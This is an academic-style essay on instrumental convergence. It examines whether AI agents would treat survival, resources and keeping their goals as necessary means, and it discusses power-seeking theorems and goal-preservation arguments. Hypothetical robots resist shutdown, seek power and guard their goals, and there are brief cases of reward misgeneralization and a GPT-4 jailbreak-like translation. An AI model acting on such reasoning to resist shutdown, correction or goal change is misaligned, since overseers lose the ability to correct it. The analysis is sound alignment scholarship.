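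If a rat stops pressing a lever after its food is devalued, it has shown only that it connects the lever with the food. It may not think that the lever is the only way to get the food. The same is true when the action is a step towards another action. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, one after the other, for sugar water. The first action is probably the closest thing to a subgoal in these experiments, but devaluing the sugar water can't show whether the rat thinks that action is necessary.

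### Reading intentions off behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention for machines that also relies on hypothetically changing outcomes. To a first approximation, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, as long as that action were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

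This definition covers subgoals. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were going to happen without the robot's effort, the robot could skip it, so it intends them all. Ward and colleagues describe the steps as necessary, but their definition doesn't require them to be. If the weighing robot's battery were guaranteed to be full anyway, leaving at once would give it the same 95 percent chance of success as charging. So the robot intends to fill its battery even though it doesn't think it has to.

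The formal definition uses a causal model, which specifies how the agent's decision and various chance events affect its utility. Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes a set of outcomes *Y* only if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π)

The set *Y* must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as the loss of Alice's car. Another clause limits the guarantee to circumstances in which the agent intends to bring about the outcomes.

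In the *subjective* version of the definition, the causal model represents the agent's beliefs. The mistaken robot therefore intends to fill its battery, because in its model it can't deliver otherwise. Ward and colleagues borrow an example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this, because in his model his uncle was still at home.

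The *behavioural* version uses an observer's model of the real environment. The observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent adopts a different policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximizes expected utility under every such change to its environment and switches policies only when it strictly gains by doing so.

They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't, on its own, why it went there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route. The two agents would have been hard to tell apart on the original levels.

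We can't apply the behavioural definition to the habit robot until we decide whether the agent is the robot as it stands or the robot together with its training process. Suppose a technician starts fitting a full battery to every robot at the depot gate. The knowing robot would go straight to the gate once it was told. The habit robot's gauge would still read 15 percent, so it would go to the dock. The robot as it stands therefore doesn't seem to intend to fill its battery. But if it kept learning and sometimes tried leaving without charging, its entry for leaving would approach 1, above the 0.9 for charging, and it would stop going to the dock. So the robot together with its training process does seem to have the intention.

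Ward and colleagues also describe a case that is a problem for their behavioural definition. The language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make the explosive. But GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or the name may have led it to put harmlessness before helpfulness, and the change in its behaviour fits either explanation.

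### Whether competence requires a model

The habit robot has only one job, and an agent with many different jobs may not be able to work the same way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue for a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. According to their theorem, an agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and an observer can recover that model from the agent's policy.

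People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. The Q-learner leaves out these probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment, that the environment has finitely many states, and that its probabilities don't change. The agent must have at least two actions, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. This last assumption rules out environments where the agent can be permanently destroyed, so the theorem doesn't directly cover agents whose survival is at stake.

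The agent takes a goal as its input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of achieving the goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or any particular design.

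In their proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a dock works 80 percent of the time. An engineer tells a robot to use it ten times and lets the robot choose whether success means the dock working at most *r* times or more than *r* times. She designs the task so that the robot's first action reveals its choice. An ideal robot picks whichever is more likely, so it bets on more than 7 when *r* is 7 and on at most 8 when *r* is 8. From this switch, the engineer can infer that the dock works between about 74 and 84 percent of the time, without looking inside the robot or testing the dock herself.

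A robot that isn't ideal may switch too early or too late. If *P̂* is the engineer's estimate, the theorem limits her error as follows:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the dock and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.20 if the robot can handle goals of depth 10, and at most about 0.06 if it can handle goals of depth 100. This limit shrinks as the depth *n* grows, even if the failure rate is high, so an agent that sometimes succeeds at very long tasks must have learned a lot about its environment.

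Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The theorem applies only to environments the agent fully observes. A sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), also covers partially observed environments.

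The theorem doesn't show that the habit robot has a model, because an agent with a single fixed goal doesn't have to choose between the many bets that the proof relies on. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. They suspect that other sets of tasks would also force an agent to learn a model, so a single goal might be enough if it were varied enough. Delivering parcels all over a large city, with docks that sometimes close, might come nearer to this than serving a single depot by a single route.

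An agent that meets their standard has to be roughly right about its environment, because they measure its success in the real world. The mistaken robot might not meet it. But they also consider an agent that does well according to its own model, accurate or not. In that case, their procedure recovers that model.

### Planning that nobody designed

An agent may not use the model that someone could extract from its choices to make those choices. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a neural network with no built-in model of its environment to find out whether it planned. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

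The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way the player would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off that square. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. The network's plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a blocked route. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved, as one would expect if the network had used the time to plan.

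They then changed the plans in puzzles with a short and a long path for the player. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the player as never stepping on the short path and as starting out on the long one. The player took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with about 30 percent for random changes of a similar size. Steering a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

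This is much better evidence of representation than good play alone, because changing the plan changed what the player did. It also shows that "model-free" describes how a network was designed and trained, not necessarily what it has learned. However, the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mostly individual examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

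### From a model to a judgement of necessity

The Sokoban network represents where a box will go. The probes don't show that it represents any push as the only one that would work. That would be a claim about every other plan as well. In terms of a model, charging is necessary if no plan without it has any chance of success:

the highest P(delivery) among plans that leave out charging = 0

If the robot's highest chance of reaching its goal without charging is above zero but lower than it would be with charging, then charging is only contributory, not necessary. This is the case for the weighing robot.

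The probabilities in a complete model determine which means are necessary, but an agent can have the model without having worked this out. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, and millions of people know the rules without knowing the answer. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

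The model may also be too rough to settle the question. Suppose a robot can handle goals of depth 100 with a failure rate of 0.1, and the engineer recovers a probability of exactly 0 that it will arrive if it leaves with a low battery. By the formula above, the true probability could still be about 2 percent. So a robot can be this competent even if its policy doesn't distinguish an impossible trip from one with a 2 percent chance of success.

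A robot that does plan often doesn't need to know whether a subgoal is necessary. Suppose it searches through its model, finds that charging and then driving has a 95 percent chance of success, and stops there because that is good enough. It charges in order to deliver, and it would give a good answer to Anscombe's question, but it hasn't checked whether every other plan would fail. If it found the dock closed, it would need to check. It could look for a plan that left out charging and, if there was none, stop searching and call the depot for help.

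## Whether survival and resources are necessary for most goals

A robot that finds the dock closed has to work out whether any plan could succeed without charging. The same question arises for survival and resources in general, and the answer limits what the knowledge condition can explain. Since knowledge requires truth, an agent that could reach its goal without surviving can't know that it has to survive, however intelligent it is. If it protects itself anyway, it must do so on some other basis, such as a false belief that it has to survive, a credence that surviving would help, or a habit.

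### Goals that do not need the agent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that survival is necessary because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line Tarsney (2025) repeats in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee itself does have to survive until it has done so. But if the goal is only that somebody in the office has coffee, a colleague or another robot could fetch it instead.

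Other goals require the agent to survive for only a short time. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. She needs to survive only until she delivers the milk. She doesn't need to improve her mind or hoard resources first, and doing either would delay the milk. Some goals even conflict with survival, as when Sia's only goal is to kill herself and she has the chance to do it now.

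Unlike survival, resources are a matter of quantity. Nearly every goal takes some resources, but an agent often has enough already, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about acquiring more. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of buying a stick of gum at the corner shop right now. He needs a dollar, but having a million wouldn't make him more likely to succeed. He also gives the example of wanting to belong to the middle class, a goal that a great fortune would defeat.

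None of this refutes the thesis, which is only about a wide range of goals. Counting the exceptions doesn't help either, because Gallow proves that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Saying that a subgoal serves *most* goals therefore requires a way to weigh one infinite set of goals against another.

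### A robot, a technician and a courier

Suppose a robot is holding a parcel when a technician comes to switch it off permanently. If the robot lets her, a courier is certain to collect the parcel and deliver it to the school. If the robot slips away, no courier will come. It can then deliver the parcel to the hospital or the library with certainty, or try to take it to the school, with a one-in-five chance of losing it on the way.

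| The robot's only end is that the parcel | Chance if switched off | Best chance if it stays on | Staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaches the hospital | 0 | 1 | is necessary |
| gets lost | 0 | 0.2 | is necessary |
| reaches any of the three addresses | 1 | 1 | makes no difference |
| reaches the school | 1 | 0.8 | hurts |

The parcel can end up in four places, counting "lost" as one. If four robots each wanted a different one of these outcomes, three of them would need to survive. But a goal can also accept more than one outcome, like the one in the third row. There are 14 goals of the form "the parcel ends up in one of these places", excluding the goal that nothing satisfies and the goal that everything satisfies. Staying on is necessary for 7 of them, makes no difference to 6, and hurts 1. So survival is necessary for three quarters of the goals if each goal is a single outcome, and for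 half if a goal can accept several.

Many agents would value several outcomes to different degrees. A robot might give the hospital a utility of 1, the school 0.9, and everything else 0. It would get 0.9 by letting the technician switch it off, and only 0.1 more by staying on. If we give each of the four outcomes a random utility, the robot does best by being switched off only when the school gets the highest number, which happens one time in four. So three in four of these robots will avoid being switched off, though some of them gain very little by it.

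The robot that wants the parcel to reach the hospital can know that it has to stay on, but only if it knows that the courier wouldn't simply follow the label. If he would, the robot could write "hospital" on the parcel and let the technician switch the robot off. It would then not need to survive for any of the three deliveries.

### What is optimal for most reward functions

Some researchers have dismissed worries about power-seeking machines, saying they come from picturing machines as people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) examines whether the worries have another basis by proving theorems that don't assume human-like instincts. The theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, which consist of a finite number of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.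 A *reward function* gives every state a number. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ as in Q-learning.

They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to collect reward from then on, across many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over *R* of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't control it, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is in a shutdown state that it can never leave, its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. If it can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there, its power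 is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The main theorem concerns actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. For example, an agent in a corridor might be able to enter a room with several states or shut down, with no way back from either. After shutting down, it can only stay in one state for ever, and it has an equivalent option in the room. The theorem implies that entering the room is optimal for at least as many reward functions as shutting down. To make this comparison, one takes any reward function, shuffles its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

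Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example with two rooms. Shutdown has a reward of 3, two states in the left room have rewards of 2 each, and two in the right room have rewards of 1 each. An agent with these rewards would shut down. But if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the agent should enter the right room, and if we swap it with one of the 2s, it should enter the left room. The rooms have more places for the 3 than shutdown, which is a single state.

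We can't infer from the theorem what the agent represents, because an optimal policy is defined only by how much reward it collects. An agent could follow one by planning, or by looking up numbers in a table. After enough trips, the habit robot's table gives the optimal policy for its small depot, so the theorem can apply to the habit robot as well as to the knowing robot. Only the mathematician has to represent shutdown as closing off other options. An optimal policy is also the best one given the true probabilities, whether or not the agent has any beliefs about them. A policy based on a broken gauge usually isn't optimal in the robot's real environment, and when it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply.

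The theorem also doesn't show that an action is necessary, because an action can be optimal even if it is only slightly better than the alternative, as it was for the robot that could gain only 0.1.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents may not be even close to optimal, and that agents can't observe everything in the real world. They extend the approach to other ways of making decisions, including random ones and ones that depend on learning. They find that many of these are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another.

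Thorstad has two objections that apply to any argument of this kind. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going into either room. Thorstad thinks a defender of the argument then has two choices. She can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case we have found a harmless way to stop them. Or she can say that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike and treat Dreamland as a single outcome, but then we can no longer use the number of states to predict what agents will do.

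The robot with the parcel illustrates the same problem. If it could tell the technician which of the school's 20 classrooms should get the parcel, there would be 23 outcomes instead of four, and the robot could bring about any one of 20 of them by being switched off. With random utilities, 20 robots in 23 would let the technician switch them off. Nobody would expect real robots to lose interest in survival just because they could specify a classroom.

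The other objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. We can swap the two numbers, but he doesn't think he could easily have ended up with the swapped values, given how people acquire values. Similarly, suppose designers train a hundred robots to get parcels to the school, and the training works on 95 of them. Those 95 will let the technician switch them off. One in four robots with random goals would do the same, but these robots got their goals from training.

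### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, Sia, might be random, and asks what would follow. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out. Sia maximizes expected utility according to her own probabilities, so unlike an optimal policy, she can be wrong about what would help her.

He draws the numbers so that no world has a higher expected number than any other, numbers above the average are as likely as numbers equally far below it, and learning Sia's number for one world reveals nothing about her number for another. It follows that for any two actions in a one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He concludes that we shouldn't think Sia more likely than not to choose what promotes her survival, her intelligence, new technology or her resources.

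He does find three weaker biases:

- *Leaving less to chance.* Suppose Sia's numbers follow the same bell curve for every world, and she can care about which action she takes as well as about its results. The more an action concentrates its probability on a few worlds, the more likely she is to choose it. In one of his illustrations, she chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.
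- *Keeping her desires.* In many simple decisions, she is more than 50 percent likely to keep her present desires when she has the chance to change them.
- *Having more choices later.* All else equal, she is more likely to choose an action that allows for more choices afterwards.

The first bias comes from averaging. If an action could lead to many worlds, the good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so the action is seldom the best or worst available. Gallow doubts that this favours Bostrom's subgoals. Sia may find it hard to foresee what she would choose with a better mind, and if she is a disruptive agent, her survival may leave more to chance than her death would.

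For the second bias, suppose Sia would certainly choose prize *a* if her desires changed, but could still choose between *a* and *b* if she kept them. She then compares one random number, for changing her desires, with the higher of two others, for keeping them. If all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. An agent whose goal is already fixed doesn't face this choice unless something threatens to change the goal.

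The third bias, towards actions that *allow* more choices, can lead Sia to risk her life, even though death would leave her with no further choices. In Gallow's example, she chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Suppose she settles on a complete plan at the start and every plan is equally likely. She can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all, so she has eleven plans, ten of which begin with a round of roulette.

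One can object that the agents in Gallow's models take prizes, press buttons and change their desires, but never gather a resource that would make their later actions more likely to succeed, or disable something that threatens them. The even-odds result also compares complete courses of action, whereas survival is a first step that many courses share. Random robots divide equally between "slip away and go to the hospital" and "be switched off", as Gallow proves. But a robot that slips away can choose among three destinations, so 75 percent of random robots slip away. Gallow can reply that this is only his third bias, and that with numbered classrooms it would favour being switched off. He doesn't claim to know which decisions a superintelligence would typically face, and says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to them.

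The assumption that Sia's numbers are independent also matters. If she wants to make paperclips, learning that she likes a world with a thousand of them tells us a lot about whether she would like a world with two thousand. Such a goal ranks worlds by a single quantity, which resources may increase in many different situations. Independent random numbers almost never produce a goal like this.

### When survival widens the choice

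Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about random goals and is more sympathetic to the idea that they favour power. His agents maximize expected utility in decision trees that end in a finite number of outcomes. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves a goal just as probable, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that an agent almost never values all outcomes equally. He doesn't assume that utilities are independent. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, according to how a random agent chooses between an option that serves the subgoal and one that doesn't:

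- *weak*, if it is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the subgoal;
- *strict*, if it is more likely to choose it;
- *absolute*, if it chooses it with probability 1.

Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. In the simplest case, one position gives an agent everything that another would and more, so convergence on the first position is strict. In a stronger case, the first position also lets the agent take any set of probabilities available in the second and shift it slightly in any direction. Suppose that if the technician switches the robot off, the parcel is equally likely to end up in any of the four places, and that by staying on, the robot could make any one of them slightly more likely. Any robot that wasn't indifferent between the places would then stay on, so the convergence is absolute.

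He applies this to survival. A dead agent can do nothing, and he supposes that a living agent could bring about the same result by choosing to do nothing, though he admits this is somewhat idealized. If so, an agent that survives can still get any result its death would have brought, so survival can't hurt. The idealization fails for the robot with the parcel, because the courier comes only if the technician switches the robot off, and the robot can't get the same result by standing still. Heirs, successors and replacement machines also often act only because their predecessor is gone.

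In such cases we can still compare positions by relabelling the outcomes. If we swap "school" and "hospital", the one thing the robot can get by being switched off becomes one of the things it can get by staying on. Tarsney proves that this guarantees only weak convergence.

Gallow has objected to defining power in a way that guarantees it is useful. He says that any ability is worth having if it requires no sacrifice, but the same is true of birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for agents that must give something up to gain power. If a position would certainly give an agent a better prospect, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the chance to reach it.

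But many positions can't be ranked. Suppose a robot can influence, but not fully control, which of three addresses a parcel reaches. With a barrier, it could rule out one address and leave the parcel equally likely to reach either of the others. With a label, it could give one address a probability of 60 percent and the others 20 percent each. A robot that likes two of the addresses equally and dislikes the third will choose the barrier, because that makes success certain instead of 80 percent likely. A robot that wants only one of the three will choose the label, which gives it a 60 percent chance instead of 50. Which choice is more common among random robots depends on whether more of them are easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's conditions leave that open. He proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, can count as a convergent subgoal under those conditions.

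Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility for any agent than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So most agents would be tempted to seek it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent wants, the thesis may not predict much about what agents will do. Tarsney does not claim that anyone will give AI agents random goals.

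### More resources than what?

A sentence such as "acquiring resources promotes almost any goal" doesn't specify what the agent would do otherwise. Sharadin argues that this omission accounts for much of the thesis's appeal. Philosophers who explain promotion in terms of probability have tried several baselines for comparison, and each has odd consequences. For example, suppose Artie will get a job if he writes to either the head of the department or the dean, and if he doesn't write to one he will write to the other. Writing to the head would guarantee him the job, but it doesn't raise his chances compared with not writing to her, because he would then write to the dean.

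Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time:

doing A *rather than B* promotes goal G if P(G | A) > P(G | B)

Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean.

Sharadin then distinguishes between having no resources, moderate resources and extreme resources. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* plausibly promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if agents have to choose between those two, and we could make moderate resources easy to get. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be dangerous if it promoted almost any goal, but it often doesn't, as with the goals of buying a stick of gum or living a middle-class life. He also considers another account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like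 what the goal describes. On that account, acquiring a large fortune doesn't promote buying gum, since having a fortune isn't part of what the goal describes.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin doubts that most possible goals are like this. He adds that *having* extreme resources might help an agent with such a goal even if *trying to get them* wouldn't, because the attempt is harder and can fail in worse ways. The distinction is fair, but its importance depends on the agent's abilities, which Bostrom assumes to be very great. Gallow objects that the cost of an action depends on what the agent wants, so we can't assume that costs fall as intelligence rises. This objection seems weak when the cost is delay, because a faster agent spends less time on a detour, whatever it is trying to achieve.

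### Weak and strong versions of the thesis

Gallow and Thorstad both separate the two halves of Bostrom's thesis. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad also distinguishes a third claim, which arguments about human extinction need:

- *Goal Realization:* there are several things that would increase the chances of success for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
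- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue several such things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose its power.

Thorstad thinks money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. He wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals can pursue a subgoal up to a point and then stop. The chess robot Omohundro imagined values only chess, so it has no other goal that would give it a reason to stop.

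The theorems are far from establishing the strongest claim. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An agent could also seek power in their sense for a harmless aim, such as saving whales. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would give in to anyone who asked for a different topping, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

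The main informal argument for the strongest claim is that people will build AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this will happen to some degree, and gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. But a system that only slightly overvalues green tea also has a wrong goal. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad thinks the known examples come mostly from simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible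 plan when somebody described it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task when nobody asks.

Even the strongest claim requires only that many agents would take power from humanity, not that their goals make it necessary. On Kant's grounds, an agent would be certain to take power only if it knew that it couldn't reach its end any other way. The robot that wants its parcel to reach the hospital might know that it has to stay on, but it couldn't know that it has to overpower humanity, because it only has to get past one technician.

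## What a fixed goal changes, and whether an agent must protect it

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a hospital and knows that the only way there is across a lawn, but its designers have also given it the goal of keeping off lawns. A person can drop an errand in a case like this. For example, a parent who learns that the only way to get a birthday toy is to steal it will normally buy something else. The robot can't drop the delivery if delivering the parcel is a fixed goal.

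### Two ways out instead of three

The consequences for means-end coherence follow in a few steps:

1. If the robot believes that it must intend to cross the lawn and doesn't intend to, it can become coherent by giving up the end, losing the belief or forming the intention.
2. Its end is fixed, so it can't give that up.
3. It must therefore lose the belief or form the intention.
4. If its evidence for the belief is good and it follows its evidence, it will keep the belief. The only thing left is to form the intention.

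An engineer can therefore predict that her robot will intend to cross the lawn if she knows that it is coherent, that its goal is fixed and that its belief about the lawn will last. If she doesn't know that the belief will last, she can't make this prediction, because the belief may change.

It can do so in two ways, because in Broome's version of the requirement, which Núñez quotes, the agent has two beliefs about the means. The robot believes that it won't deliver the parcel without crossing the lawn, and that it won't cross the lawn unless it intends to now. It could lose the first belief by finding a path, and the second by deciding that a gardener will push it across or that it can make up its mind later.

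If keeping off lawns is a fixed goal too, the robot can't coherently intend to drive over the grass either, and only its beliefs can change. The coherence requirement doesn't forbid it to change them for bad reasons. A robot that checked only whether its attitudes were coherent could pass by deleting its map, but it would then be ignoring its evidence, like the student who talks herself out of needing to study. A robot can also ignore evidence less obviously, by searching unevenly. It is sensible to look for a path before driving over the grass, but a robot that double-checks every report that there is no path and accepts the first doubtful report that there is one is letting its goals determine its beliefs.

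A robot that maximizes expected utility has less reason to deceive itself. It evaluates deleting its map using the probabilities it has beforehand, and according to those, no path will appear afterwards. It also has an option missing from the list above. If it dislikes crossing lawns more than it values delivering, it can stay where it is and still value delivery as much as before. So a goal can be fixed in the sense that the agent always values it, even if the agent doesn't always intend to achieve it. The third way out is closed only when the intention is fixed too.

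Fixing an end doesn't make the means to it any more justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for doing so. On a theory that ties reasons to what is valuable, he has no reason to press it. But if he can neither give up his end nor honestly doubt what the button does, he can be coherent only by intending to press it. This seems to bring back the bootstrapping problem, which the wide-scope version of the requirement avoided by letting people satisfy it by giving up bad ends. One could reply that agents ought not always to be coherent, and that it would be much better for the madman to stay incoherent.

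### Keeping a goal and having to keep it

A goal can stay the same for different reasons. One robot keeps its goal because nobody ever tries to change it. Another keeps its goal because its designers stored it in memory the robot can't alter. A third could change its goal, but works out that it will deliver more parcels if it doesn't. All three have fixed goals, and the steps above apply equally to each.

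Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity applies to the third robot. An agent is more likely to act for its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes the same argument, that future versions of an agent are more likely to achieve its final goal if they pursue it too. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change routinely as it learns.

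He considers goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software agents that can copy themselves. But he also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals deliberately:

- It may want others to trust it. An agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, can make deals that they would otherwise refuse.
- Others may have preferences about its goals, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate.
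- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

Keeping a goal is therefore usually a contributory means to achieving it, but sometimes it doesn't help at all. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver parcels, and its manager will scrap any robot with that goal and tell the others to deliver parcels. The robot may get more parcels delivered by adopting the goal of obeying her instead.

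### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject Bostrom's argument. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the required means to the goals it has.
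2. If an agent abandons a goal, and the goal therefore goes unachieved, this failure happens after the agent has abandoned it.
3. By then it is no longer the agent's goal, so means-rationality doesn't require the agent to do anything about it.
4. So an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
5. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.
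6. So the thesis can't show that a rational agent has to preserve its goals.

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and she leaves it half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not instrumentally irrational at any time.

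The argument includes the fifth premise because ends-rationality might give an agent reasons to keep its goals. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, commenters brought up Gandhi, who would presumably refuse any change that would make him willing to murder. Southan replied that someone who believes murder is wrong may have a reason to avoid becoming a murderer, but that the convergence thesis can't rely on such moral beliefs. Defenders of the convergence thesis usually combine it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so they can't assume that a superintelligence chooses its ends for good reasons. If it did, it might also find good reasons to change them.

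Southan makes a similar point about well-being. If the last human on earth gives up the goal of having consistent values, and this makes her life worse, she has made a mistake about her own good. An AI may have no well-being, in which case it can't make that mistake. A goal that designers have made impossible to change doesn't support instrumental convergence either, because the agent keeps it for an unrelated reason.

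Southan grants that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so is usually rational. He denies only that abandoning the goal is *irrational*, and he says that the argument doesn't predict what an agent will do. This is compatible with Bostrom's claim that intelligent agents are likely to preserve their goals, since Bostrom doesn't claim that abandoning them would be irrational. To refute him, one would have to show that such agents are no more likely to do what helps them achieve their goals than to do something else that rationality permits.

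### The moment of decision

The most serious objection concerns the time before the goal changes. On the first day Marian still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that it won't be if she leaves the button alone. One critic in the discussion argues that she is irrational at this point, because keeping her goal is a necessary means to a blue wall, and she decides not to take that means while she still has the goal.

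Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. Marian would do so if she poured away the paint, because tomorrow she would still want a blue wall but have nothing to paint it with. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that has lost a goal is no longer failing at a goal it has.

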